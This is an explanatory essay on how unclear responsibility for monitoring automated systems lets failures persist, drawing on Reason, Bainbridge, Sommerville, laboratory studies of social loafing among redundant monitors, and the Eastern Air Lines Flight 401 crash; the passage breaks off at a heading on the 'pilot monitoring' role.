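# Unclear responsibility for monitoring automated decisions, and the failures it hides

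## What monitoring responsibility and latent failure mean

When an organisation automates a task, somebody still has to check, while the system is in use, whether it works as intended, and raise the alarm if it does not. This work is monitoring, and monitoring responsibility is the duty of a named person, team or organisation to do it. Where nobody clearly holds that duty, a fault can persist for a long time, because everyone near the system has some reason to think that someone else is checking. It is harder to tell whether the unclear duty causes the harm or is merely present when the harm happens.

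Suppose a lender buys a credit model, software that scores loan applicants and in practice determines who gets a loan, with little human judgement in each case. This is usually called automated decision-making. The provider, the company that developed the model, used the records of people who borrowed when interest rates were low. In January rates rise, and the model keeps approving people who can no longer afford the repayments. Engineers call this drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the data or the setting departs from what the system was built on. The provider assumes that the lender's data team is comparing scores with repayments, since only the lender has the repayment records. The data team installed the model but didn't build it, and assumes that the provider tests its own product. The loan officers notice an occasional odd approval and assume that someone more senior is tracking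 the figures. A monthly comparison would have revealed the problem by August, but nobody makes one, and the lender finds out the following March, when the finance department asks about the losses.

### Active and latent failures

The terms "active failure" and "latent failure" come from the psychologist James Reason's *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). An active failure is an error or malfunction that takes effect at once, such as a missed reading or a wrong command. A latent failure is a weakness in a system or organisation that does no visible harm until other events expose it. In Reason's account, pilots, train drivers and control-room staff commit most of the active failures. Latent failures come mainly from designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance crews, who work far from the controls. A failure counts as latent if it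 was present well before anyone could have recognised that an accident was under way.

One of Reason's cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The crew sailed with the bow doors open, which was an active failure. Understaffing, overwork and strong pressure from management to keep a tight schedule contributed to this. Reason also cited data from nuclear power, where an industry body had traced 180 incidents reported in 1983 and 1984 to 387 root causes. He estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of those causes. These figures depend on the investigators' habits in deciding what to call a root cause.

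A monitoring duty that nobody owns fits the definition of a latent failure unusually well, because most other neglected jobs are soon noticed. If loan officers stop opening applications, a queue forms within the day and customers complain, but if nobody compares the credit model's scores with repayments, work continues as usual. While the system is healthy, the lender receives no reports of problems for months, whether or not anyone is monitoring it. The difference shows only when the automation goes wrong and the lender doesn't get the report that would have alerted it.

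The gap is hard for managers to notice. Reason observed that feedback on production is quick and unambiguous. The lender, for example, knows every evening how many loans it has made. He described feedback on safety as intermittent, often deceptive, and perhaps compelling only after a major accident.

Reason defined latent failures as decisions or actions, which doesn't quite fit the lender, where nobody decided that the model should go unwatched. On the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, he later used the term "latent conditions" instead. As Larouzee and Le Coze recount in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), the change recognized that a decision can leave a weakness behind without having been an error itself. Buying the credit model, for example, may have been a good decision.

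### Operators turned into monitors

Assigning the duty to someone is not enough, because people are bad at monitoring. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate partly because they think human operators are unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators must then watch whether the automatic system works, and take over or call for help when it does not.

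Bainbridge doubted that operators could monitor an automated plant reliably. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Operators also stop checking properly once the automation has run acceptably for a long period. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its risk warrants, usually because it has been reliable. The classic remedy is to make the operator keep a written log, but Bainbridge thought little of it because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

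Managers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Nobody can follow a fast computer's decisions in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard the operator should apply. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. She therefore advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

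Only some of this applies to the lender. Bainbridge was arguing from other people's studies, and the half-hour limit concerns someone watching for rare events as they happen. A monthly comparison of scores and repayments takes an afternoon and does not require that vigilance. The problem of knowledge does apply, because a loan officer looking at a single file cannot tell a bad approval from a case where the model has detected something the officer missed. Complacency also applies. It differs from unclear responsibility because a complacent monitor knows whose job it is to check, though in both cases nobody makes the check.

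In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) took Bainbridge's "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem worse, and criticized their own discipline's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation on those grounds. A new rule requiring bored operators to watch more closely would probably be an example of such a solution.

### Five ways the duty can be unclear

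"Nobody was responsible" covers several different situations, and they need different repairs. The computer scientist Ian Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, listed six "responsibility vulnerabilities", states of a system in which somebody may fail to carry out a duty and the wider system fails as a result. He also discussed shared duties and duties without authority. His categories line up only roughly with the five ways in which a monitoring duty can be unclear:

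| How the duty is unclear | What it would look like at the lender | Nearest idea in Sommerville |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to nobody | No contract, procedure or job description mentions checking the model's accuracy | Unassigned responsibility |
| Shared without division | Management asks the data team and the finance department to keep an eye on the model, and does not say who does what | Joint responsibility |
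| Split between organisations | The provider knows the model, the lender holds the repayment records, and the contract is silent on who compares them | Shared responsibility across organisations |
| Assigned but not communicated | A policy gives the duty to the "model owner", who has never seen the policy | Uncommunicated responsibility |
| Assigned on paper to someone who cannot do it | A compliance officer signs off the model each quarter without access to the scores | Misassigned responsibility, overload, or responsibility without authority |

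Sommerville's categories fit monitoring least well when responsibility is shared. By "duplicated responsibility" he means that two parties each believe they hold a duty and both act on it, which wastes effort or produces inconsistent records. With monitoring, the worry is instead that each party will leave the work to the other. Psychologists call the loss of effort under shared responsibility social loafing. His joint responsibility, where several people agree among themselves who does what, is closer to this case, and it is harmless as long as they do agree.

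He is more pessimistic about duties that cross from one organisation to another. The contracts that should divide the work are often vague and sometimes entirely implicit, and the parties may have to go to court to resolve the gaps, normally after something has failed. *Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis* (Lock, Storer and Sommerville, 2009) presents a method designed for such systems, one of several for mapping duties. The hazard it describes is a person, an organisation or a piece of software failing to carry out an assigned responsibility. Including software is sensible, since an alarm can be given a monitoring task, but it also brings back Bainbridge's question of who monitors the alarm.

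Responsibility assigned only on paper is probably the easiest case to miss, because an auditor who asks for a name will get one. The named person may lack the skill, the time, or authority over the people whose help the job requires. Baxter and Sommerville (2011), in *Responsibility Modelling for Resilience*, define responsibilities as duties that agents discharge using some resources in a particular context. By that definition, the compliance officer holds little more than a title, because they have no access to the scores.

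Fragility, one of Sommerville's six categories, has no counterpart in the table. It occurs when a critical duty has no deputy to take over while its holder is away. This is dangerous, but it is still clear whose duty it was.

He also separates two senses of "responsible" that people often confuse after an accident. Causal responsibility lies with whoever has to make something happen or prevent it, and consequential responsibility with whoever takes the blame. The lender's chief executive may answer for the losses without having had the task of checking the model. Monitoring responsibility is causal, so finding someone to blame does not show that anyone had the job of monitoring.

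### Four questions to put to a failure

Was there a signal? Who could see it? Whose duty was it to look? Could that person act?

Because a loan has to run for a while before it can go bad, the lender had no signal until the summer, when borrowers with good scores began to miss payments. Some faults never produce a signal. If the model also rejects people who would have repaid, no repayment record will show it. A named monitor could do nothing about that without the means to create a signal, for instance by lending to a small random sample of the applicants the model rejects.

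The data team could see the signal because it had access to both scores and repayments. The provider could see it only if the lender sent it the repayment records. Loan officers saw only individual files, so each bad loan looked like bad luck to them.

Who was responsible for monitoring depends on the documents and instructions that existed at the time. Witnesses' later accounts of what was obvious are poor evidence. An analyst who notices the drift also prevents little if they can neither suspend the model nor get a hearing from someone who can. Reason made the same point about safety information in general, arguing that no amount of it helps unless somebody acts on it in time.

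If there was no signal, there is usually no reason to blame unclear responsibility, unless the signal was missing because nobody had the job of setting one up.

### The hindsight objection

Investigators can find unclear responsibility after almost any accident, because they work backwards from a known outcome and every organisation has some loosely described duties. The "Swiss cheese" model is the popular picture of Reason's theory, in which defences are slices of cheese and weaknesses are the holes. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) criticised it on similar grounds in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, arguing that latent conditions are often there all the time and look like causes only because an accident happened.

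Young and colleagues' main example was a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Bangkok in September 1999. The captain told the first officer to abandon the landing and climb away, then about four seconds later pulled back the thrust levers without saying anything. The official investigators, following Reason's model, reported deficiencies in the company's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues thought these trivial beside the captain's act, and claimed that if the act was irrational, none of the latent failures was relevant. That claim goes too far, because the aircraft aquaplaned and the deficiencies concerned waterlogged runways. Their general complaint about this use of Reason's model is still a good one.

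Reason had come to share part of this criticism. Young and colleagues report two conference talks from 2003 in which he conceded that the more exhaustive an inquiry is, the more remote factors it will find, and that the presence of such factors does not distinguish accidents from normal operation. In 1990, he had compared latent failures to pathogens resident in the body and warned that the comparison would be worthless if investigators could identify the failures only in retrospect.

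Sommerville's chapter describes a case of unclear responsibility that involved no accident. Nurses in a British hospital had to record free beds in a database, but they reported to a different manager from the one with authority over bed allocation. They updated the database late, and sometimes held a bed back on purpose so that a patient they knew would not lose a planned operation. The database was rarely accurate, but allocation worked well enough most of the time because the bed manager, a former nurse, knew not to trust it when beds ran short and walked round the wards to check. If a patient had died waiting for a bed, an inquiry would very likely have identified the unclear responsibility as a cause.

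An investigator who claims that unclear responsibility contributed to a failure has to show that a named monitor would have caught the fault in time. This test follows from Reason's theory that each contributing cause of an accident is necessary, though none is sufficient. A fair test changes only who is assigned to monitor and keeps everything else the same, including the signal and the workload. It also assumes an ordinary monitor, with the weaknesses that Bainbridge described.

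The lack of a monitor explains at most some of the lender's bad loans. The model went wrong in January, a monthly comparison would have shown the problem by August, and the lender noticed it the following March. Assigning someone to monitor the model would not have prevented the bad loans made from January to July. It could have prevented those made from August to February, seven of the fourteen months, but only if the person reading the August figures could have stopped the model.

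Real cases are rarely this clear, because nobody observes what would have happened if the duty had been clear. Several causes can also pass the counterfactual test at once, so passing it does not make the unclear duty the main cause. The choice of label also affects where investigators look. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) worries that the term "automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance challenges" directs it to the operator, while neither does much to hold organisations to account for known problems with human monitoring. "Unclear responsibility" directs attention to management, which is the wrong place to look if there was no signal to see or if a monitor with a clear duty looked and missed it.

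## Experiments with two people monitoring the same automation

Psychologists can compare different divisions of duty in a laboratory, which is impossible with a past accident. They can give two groups the same automated system to watch, tell one group that each person is solely responsible and the other that they share the job with a partner, and count how often each group checks the system. Most experiments of this kind come from the Technische Universität Berlin. The experiments cover only one of the five ways a monitoring duty can be unclear, which is when people share it without dividing it. Their results do not all agree.

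Organisations often assign the same checking task to two people, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. For example, two pilots watch the same autopilot, and two radiologists read the same mammogram. Researchers call this human redundancy. Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

### What a second monitor should add

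If one monitor catches 80% of faults, a second who is equally good and works independently will catch 80% of the faults the first misses, so the pair misses only 4%. But if sharing the job makes both less careful, and each catches only 55%, the pair misses 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, which is about the same as one monitor working alone.

If a person working alone catches a share *p* of the faults, a pair gains nothing once each member's share falls to 1 − √(1 − *p*). Someone who catches 95% alone reaches that point at about 78%, a relative loss of 18%. Someone who catches 80% reaches it at about 55%, a loss of 31%, and someone who catches 40% reaches it at about 23%, a loss of 44%. Loafing therefore cancels the benefit of a partner most easily when one person already catches most faults alone. Experimenters who choose an easy check are more likely to conclude that redundancy fails than those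 who choose a hard one.

All of this assumes that the two people miss different faults. If both rely on the same misleading display, adding a second person helps little, however hard they work.

### The chemical plant experiments

In two early experiments with aircrews, pairs were no better than single people at catching automation failures, but the experimenters did not measure how much each person monitored. Domeinski and colleagues in 2007, and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel in 2013, counted the checks. People who believed that a crewmate was watching the same automation checked it less than people who believed they were alone, and were more likely to miss a failure. But the people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have done better.

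Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, set out to compare a pair's combined work with one person's. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, did three jobs at once in a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room. They ordered chemicals by mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant by working valves in the right sequence, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To verify a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two raw readings with the mouse. If they had not started within five seconds, the chamber disappeared. There were 144 chambers in about 48 minutes. The experimenters told participants that the automation was reliable but imperfect, though it never failed.

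In one group, each person did all three jobs alone. In the other, each person did the monitoring job with a partner who sat behind a partition. The partners could not talk, and the experimenters told them that only the team's result would count.

People working alone fully checked 112.28 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner each checked 84.56, about a quarter fewer. When Cymek and colleagues counted every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked, the pairs averaged 125.00, but the difference from people working alone was not statistically significant.

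They concluded in their summary that loafing can "fully compensate" the gain from redundancy, which slightly overstates the result. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so the pairs achieved roughly half of the extra coverage that a second person should bring. With 36 participants, a real gain of that size could easily fail a significance test. The experiment does establish that individuals did less when they shared the job. Because the assignment was random, the sharing must have caused the drop. Accident investigators almost never have such strong evidence of cause.

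The gap also widened as the session went on. People working alone checked slightly more in later blocks, perhaps because they were getting quicker, while those with partners checked slightly less. Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first two of twelve blocks. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how liable or motivated they said they felt, so asking them whether they took the monitoring seriously would probably not have revealed the difference in checking.

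Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments with a similar task and an added third group. Some participants worked alone, some shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation, and some shared it but expected individual feedback after the experiment. Those who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer automation failures. Even together, they did not outperform a single person. Those who expected individual feedback checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they outperformed a single person.

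If each partner catches 25% fewer failures than a person working alone, two independent monitors should still catch more between them than one person would, unless that person catches about 89% of failures or more. So either the people working alone were that good, or partners tended to overlook the same failures, or the pairs had a small advantage that the statistics did not detect.

The feedback result is probably the most useful for anyone organising monitoring. Both sharing groups had the same joint duty and no division of labour, but only in one did people expect feedback on their own performance. Managers can apparently leave a duty shared and still get full effort, as long as they track who checked what.

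### One check after the other

In many workplaces, the two people work at different times. For example, one nurse calculates a dose and another repeats the calculation later. The second nurse may see the first result or may work without seeing it, which is called a blinded check.

Cymek and Manzey tested blinded and nonblinded checks in 2022, again in a simulated chemical plant where participants had other jobs to do at the same time. Cymek (2024) recounts in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that they found no loafing in either position when the check was blinded. Second checkers who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner verified substantially less and found fewer defects. They didn't put the effort they saved into the other job, for which they alone were responsible. Even so, pairs in both experiments checked more products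 and found more defects than people working alone.

Cymek removed the competing jobs in her 2024 experiments. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and had to ignore the letter F. The images were blurred except in a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image they uncovered and for how long. Only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E. A coloured frame around the images put participants under mild time pressure. The partners' computers were not actually connected, and Cymek combined their scores afterwards.

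Sixty people took part in the blinded experiment and 57 in the other, where the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but came from a script. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session and absent in the last quarter, which left nine targets for the second inspector to find.

| Group | Blinded: targets found, average per nine | Not blinded: targets found among the last nine | Not blinded: seconds per image | Not blinded: false alarms |
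|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3.58 | 3.21 | 7.62 | 1.58 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 | 8.89 | 3.84 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 | 7.02 | 0.42 |
| Pair combined | 6.38 | 6.06 | 16.04 | 4.28 |

Cymek preregistered a prediction that both blinded inspectors would loaf, but neither spent less time, searched less of the image or found fewer targets than people working alone. One person working alone found 40% of the targets, so two independent solo inspectors should find about 64% between them. The pair found slightly more, about 71%.

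When the check was not blinded, the second inspectors spent significantly less time than the first and raised fewer false alarms. Neither group differed significantly from people working alone in time spent or targets found, so this was not clear loafing either. Cymek suggests that the first inspectors may have worked a little harder because a colleague would see their marks. The pairs again found far more targets than single inspectors, but their combined score is somewhat artificial because the second inspectors never saw the real marks of the first inspectors whose scores Cymek added to theirs.

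One reason these pairs succeeded where the chemical plant pairs had struggled is that someone who finds 40% of the targets leaves a lot for a partner to find. Cymek also points to workload, since people with several tasks may be more tempted to neglect one that somebody else is also doing. Her experiments differ in more than one way, so they can't show which factor matters more.

### Checking after a robot

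A person who reviews an automated system's output is in much the same position as a second inspector who can see the first inspector's marks. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while the others received boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects. Panda could not inspect anything, and the experimenters had prepared the marks. The marks covered every defect in the first three blocks of the experiment but left out five in the fourth and last.

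Both groups uncovered a similar share of each board, around 90%, and their search time fell from about 19 seconds a board to about 11. They also gave similar ratings of their own effort, performance and sense of responsibility. But the people working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five unmarked defects, while those working after the robot found 3.30.

Cymek and colleagues think that the students with the robot kept moving the window over the board but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, a log of their activity would have shown nothing wrong. Bainbridge also worried that operators might write down readings without noticing them.

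The result is significant only on a one-sided test. That test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but the evidence is weaker than the reported difference of one defect suggests. The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result, since people who search for rare things tend to miss them, with or without a partner. Each block contained 24 defects. The people working alone saw no marks and found about 80% of the defects over the whole experiment, whereas the robot's partners had not encountered an unmarked defect before the last block. The experiment does not separate this effect from social loafing or automation complacency. The distinction may not matter in practice, but it matters for the question of responsibility, because these students said they felt responsible and missed the defects anyway, so telling them more firmly that the job was theirs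 might have changed nothing.

An earlier experiment with robots found no loafing in performance. Onnasch and Panayotidis had people work alone, with a human partner or with a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls. The numbers of bags and mistakes did not differ between these conditions. Participants reported making somewhat less effort with the robot, but this was only a trend.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found the same mismatch between activity and detection in people working without a partner. Its 36 participants oversaw AI agents that did the work for them. They kept testing and reviewing the results, but their checks could not have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied considerably.

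### Partners who make mistakes

People sometimes work harder in a team because they think a colleague is weak, which psychologists call social compensation. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) reports an experiment on checking documents, which found that redundancy can strengthen accountability or obscure it. According to Cymek, second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable colleague, but did not cut back when they followed a less reliable one.

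Something similar may have happened in materials testing, where inspectors look for flaws inside metal parts. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) ran two experiments in which inspectors, mostly trainees, evaluated ultrasonic images. In one, inspectors who believed that somebody would repeat their work tried as hard as those who worked alone. In the other, she reports that second checkers performed better when told that their predecessor was highly experienced, although she had expected them to relax. Cymek, describing the same experiment, says only that detection did not differ between the groups.

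The supposedly experienced predecessor had found only 66% of the flaws, and the checkers could see the misses. Those misses seem to have influenced them more than the predecessor's reputation did. Bertović offers social compensation as one explanation and the limits of her method as another.

If compensation is real, monitoring declines most when the checker works behind a partner, human or automatic, that rarely fails. A checker who has found nothing for a year, and so lacks the encouragement of regularly catching mistakes, has reasonably learned that looking is a waste of time. Cymek suggests that trainee screeners work behind somebody who is good but not perfect, so that they learn early that their own check matters.

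### The dispute over overlapping duties

These experiments bear on an old disagreement in the study of accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karl Weick and others studied organisations that run hazardous technology with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They call these high-reliability organisations and count overlapping duties among their strengths. Many people watch the same landing on a carrier's flight deck, and a junior sailor who sees a hazard is expected to stop the landing.

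The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory holds that in systems with many hidden interactions and little slack, serious accidents will happen sooner or later, and that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he warned that adding guards to nuclear plants could make them less secure. He argued that one failure may defeat several safeguards at once, people may shirk because others are on duty, and those who feel well protected may take more risks.

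Sagan also considered what happens if each additional person lowers everybody's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews lose the advantage and eventually do worse. With the invented monitors from earlier, and a loss of 15 percentage points for each person added, the figures are:

| Monitors | Each catches | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
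| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 88% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 35% | 82% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |

The shape of this curve depends entirely on the assumed loss, which nobody has measured for crews of four or five. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that they are coherent but not how much real guards shirk. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sensibly replied that Sagan's arguments call for careful thought about how many guards to use but do not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit, a point Sagan had already acknowledged.

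The Berlin experiments support both sides. Individuals made less effort when they shared a monitoring task at the same time and expected to be evaluated only as a team, as Sagan would predict. But none of these experiments found that a pair did significantly worse than one person, and several found that it did much better. The outcome seems to depend more on how the organisation arranges the overlap than on the overlap itself.

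Individual feedback is the best supported condition, because Cymek varied it directly, and blinding is the next best supported. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people looked for misrouted trains in pairs for 32 minutes, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Everyone worked in pairs, so the experiment did not test whether either kind of pair is more accurate than one person. In Cymek's mammogram experiments, blinding made almost no difference to what the pair found, but in the chemical plant task it affected how hard the second checker worked.

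The two conditions can conflict. Letting the second checker see the first checker's work may keep the first honest, but it also tempts the second to rely on that work. Hiding it keeps the second check independent but makes both people more anonymous. A supervisor can avoid the choice by keeping the two records separate and then reviewing each person's own. At the lender, the data team and the finance department would each prepare a monthly comparison without seeing the other's, and each comparison would carry the name of the person who made it.

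The carrier's crew also differ from the Berlin pairs in that they can see and talk to one another, they hold distinct positions, and anyone who stays silent may have to explain why. The Berlin students sat behind partitions with identical screens and a joint score. Such an experiment is a poor test of what the high-reliability researchers were describing, though it is a fair test of two people duplicating each other's work in private.

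### From students to working crews

Most of the participants were students or came from a university pool. The sessions lasted about 30 to 90 minutes, nobody could get hurt, and participants lost nothing by missing a defect. It is unclear which way this biases the results, because workers may loaf less when lives depend on them but more after many quiet night shifts. Participants in a laboratory also know that somebody is observing them, which may reduce loafing. Cymek, in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, named the laboratory setting as the main limitation and called for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces.

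The limited evidence from working professionals mostly concerns work without automation. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to hospitalised children. The nurses nearly always did the required double check, but rarely did it independently. Usually one nurse gave the other information that could influence the answer, and this kind of check did not reduce errors compared with a single nurse checking. Double checks took more than six minutes on average. In mammography, according to Cymek's review of the literature, some researchers found that a second reader detects slightly more cancers, others found no difference, and some found that the extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

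McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare and reported that two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. This is striking because many industries treat two-person checks as an obvious safeguard. However, the finding is hard to reconcile with Cymek's 2018 results for pairs who expected individual feedback, and the review predates her two mammogram experiments.

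The size of the effect also limits what it can explain. In the crewmate experiment, sharing the duty reduced checking by a quarter, but people still checked 59% of the diagnoses. At that rate, a fault visible in every check would be unlikely to go unnoticed for long. When a fault goes unnoticed for months because no one looks at all, social loafing is probably too weak an explanation. More likely, nobody was assigned the task, or the people assigned to it could not see the signal. The experiments provide little evidence about either situation, because the experimenters told every participant exactly what to check and how.

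## Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 and the creation of the monitoring pilot

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 on its way from New York to Miami flew into the Florida Everglades while the people on its flight deck were trying to work out whether the nose gear was down. It was carrying 163 passengers and 13 crew. Ninety-nine people died in the crash and two more later died of their injuries. Investigators found nothing broken before impact except two burnt-out bulbs in an indicator light. Unlike the participants in the Berlin experiments, this crew had only a general rule that one pilot should be watching.

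### The last five minutes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973) is unusually precise because the aircraft carried a new type of recorder, from which investigators printed 62 separate measurements.

As the crew prepared to land, the green light that confirms the nose gear is locked did not come on. They broke off the approach and climbed to 2,000 feet, and a controller sent them west over the Everglades. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took out the light's lens assembly and jammed it while putting it back. The captain tried to help him and sent the second officer, who was the flight engineer, into a bay under the flight deck to look at the gear through an optical sight. The second officer could see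 nothing in the dark. An Eastern maintenance specialist in the observer's seat joined the discussion and eventually went below too.

The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 2,000 feet, but a pilot could release this altitude hold by pushing or pulling on the control wheel with a force of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two autopilots was in use. The autopilot would then stay on and keep steering, but it would hold the angle of the nose instead of the altitude, and the pilots could change that angle with light pressure on the wheel. When the altitude hold released, one light on the panel went out and the altitude indication disappeared from the pilots' displays, but there was no alarm.

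The altitude hold released 288 seconds before impact, just as the captain was telling the second officer to go below. The NTSB thought he might have pushed the control wheel as he turned to speak, but could not establish this. *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later review by the Federal Aviation Administration, calls the event an autopilot disconnection. That is slightly misleading because the autopilot stayed on, which probably made the change harder to notice.

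At first the aircraft lost only 100 feet. The crew took about 30 seconds to notice, and one of the pilots corrected it. A longer descent began a little over two minutes before impact. One or both pilots had reduced the thrust, either by bumping the throttles or by adjusting the speed without looking at the altimeter. When the aircraft was 250 feet too low, a chime sounded for half a second, and nobody on the voice recording commented on it. An amber light should have started flashing at the same time, but on Eastern's aircraft that light did not work below 2,500 feet.

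About a minute later, the approach controller in Miami saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar display. He asked the crew, "how are things comin' along out there?" but did not mention altitude. They said they would like to come back, and he gave them a heading for the turn. He later testified that he had called because the flight was nearing the edge of his airspace and had not doubted its safety. His equipment sometimes showed a wrong altitude for up to three radar sweeps, and he was handling five other flights.

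During the turn, the first officer said that the crew had done something to the altitude and asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The captain had time only to ask what was happening.

### Whose job it was to watch

Throughout the descent, working altimeters and vertical speed indicators on both sides of the flight deck showed that the aircraft was losing altitude, and both pilots could see them from their seats. Either pilot could have stopped the descent by pulling back on the wheel, as one of them had done a few minutes earlier.

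It is harder to say whose duty it was to look. Eastern's training required one pilot to monitor the aircraft's progress at all times, and the captain was supposed to divide the work before anyone started on a problem, but he never did. The NTSB found that he had failed to make sure that a pilot was monitoring, and that nobody had positively taken over control when the autopilot went on. Of the five kinds of unclear duty, this is closest to a duty that people share without dividing it.

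The captain could see that the first officer was busy with the light, and leaned over to help him. Because the first officer was the pilot flying, one could argue that he was clearly responsible for the flight path and neglected it. If so, the captain was treating the light as more important than the flight path.

The controller, by contrast, had no duty to act, because the FAA had no procedure requiring controllers to warn crews that they were too near the ground. The NTSB thought that everyone in the system had some responsibility to point out an apparent danger, whatever their main job. That is a reasonable ethical principle, but a controller who doubts his display and has no procedure to follow is a weak safeguard.

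If the captain had told the first officer to leave the light alone and watch the instruments, ordinary monitoring would very probably have caught the descent. This is clearer than in most accidents, because the descent lasted more than two minutes and the crew had noticed a much smaller loss of height within 30 seconds while distracted. The limits on vigilance that worried Bainbridge hardly matter over two minutes.

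Other changes would probably have saved the aircraft, such as a working amber light or a direct question from the controller about altitude. The NTSB also thought company policy might have left the pilots unfamiliar with the autopilot mode they were in. Eastern did not allow them to fly in it, so they did not know how little force on the wheel would change the aircraft's path. The investigators warned that crews were relying more on autopilots as the equipment became more reliable, a pattern known as automation complacency.

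The crew of Flight 401 apparently made no checks for two minutes because they were all occupied with the same small repair. Social loafing is a poor explanation for this, because people who shared a check in the Berlin experiments still made more than half of the checks.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the crew's failure to monitor the instruments and their preoccupation with the light. It discussed the division of duties only in the analysis and findings. In its review, the FAA says the NTSB also blamed "an improper division of duties", which seems to read a later interpretation back into the original report. The NTSB's 1973 recommendations dealt with equipment, crash survival and procedures for controllers, not with how a captain should divide the work. The NTSB also urged the FAA to speed up its proposed rule on ground proximity warning devices.

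### Crew resource management

The FAA counts the crash among those that led airlines to adopt crew resource management, which is training in how a crew divides its work, shares information and questions mistakes. According to the FAA, the captain of a 1972 airliner had absolute control, and the rest of the crew tended to wait for his orders before acting. The FAA suggests that the captain of Flight 401 could have flown the aircraft himself, given the first officer the checklist, the radios and the faulty light, and sent the flight engineer to inspect the gear.

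The NTSB asked the FAA in January 1990 to require the training. Airlines were still providing it voluntarily four years later, when the NTSB sent its *Safety Recommendation* (1994) to the FAA. The FAA eventually made the training mandatory.

The 1994 letter accompanied a larger NTSB study, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). It covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 for which the NTSB had conducted a major investigation and cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The reviewers identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, or 84%.

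This well-known figure is weak evidence of how well crews monitor in general. When a colleague catches a mistake in time, there is usually no accident to investigate, so a sample of accidents overrepresents mistakes that nobody caught. The NTSB acknowledged that its sample did not necessarily represent all flights. It also counted failing to notice a mistake together with noticing it and keeping quiet, because accident records rarely show which happened. The two failures need different remedies, since a clearer duty to monitor may help someone who wasn't looking but does much less for someone who is afraid to speak.

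The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights, although the NTSB declined to draw a conclusion from that alone. The mistakes that most often went unchallenged were captains' failures to act, such as continuing a badly prepared landing when they should have abandoned it. A first officer who objects to a decision may seem to be challenging the captain's authority. It is also hard to know when to object to a failure to act, because the captain usually still has time to act.

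### From "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring"

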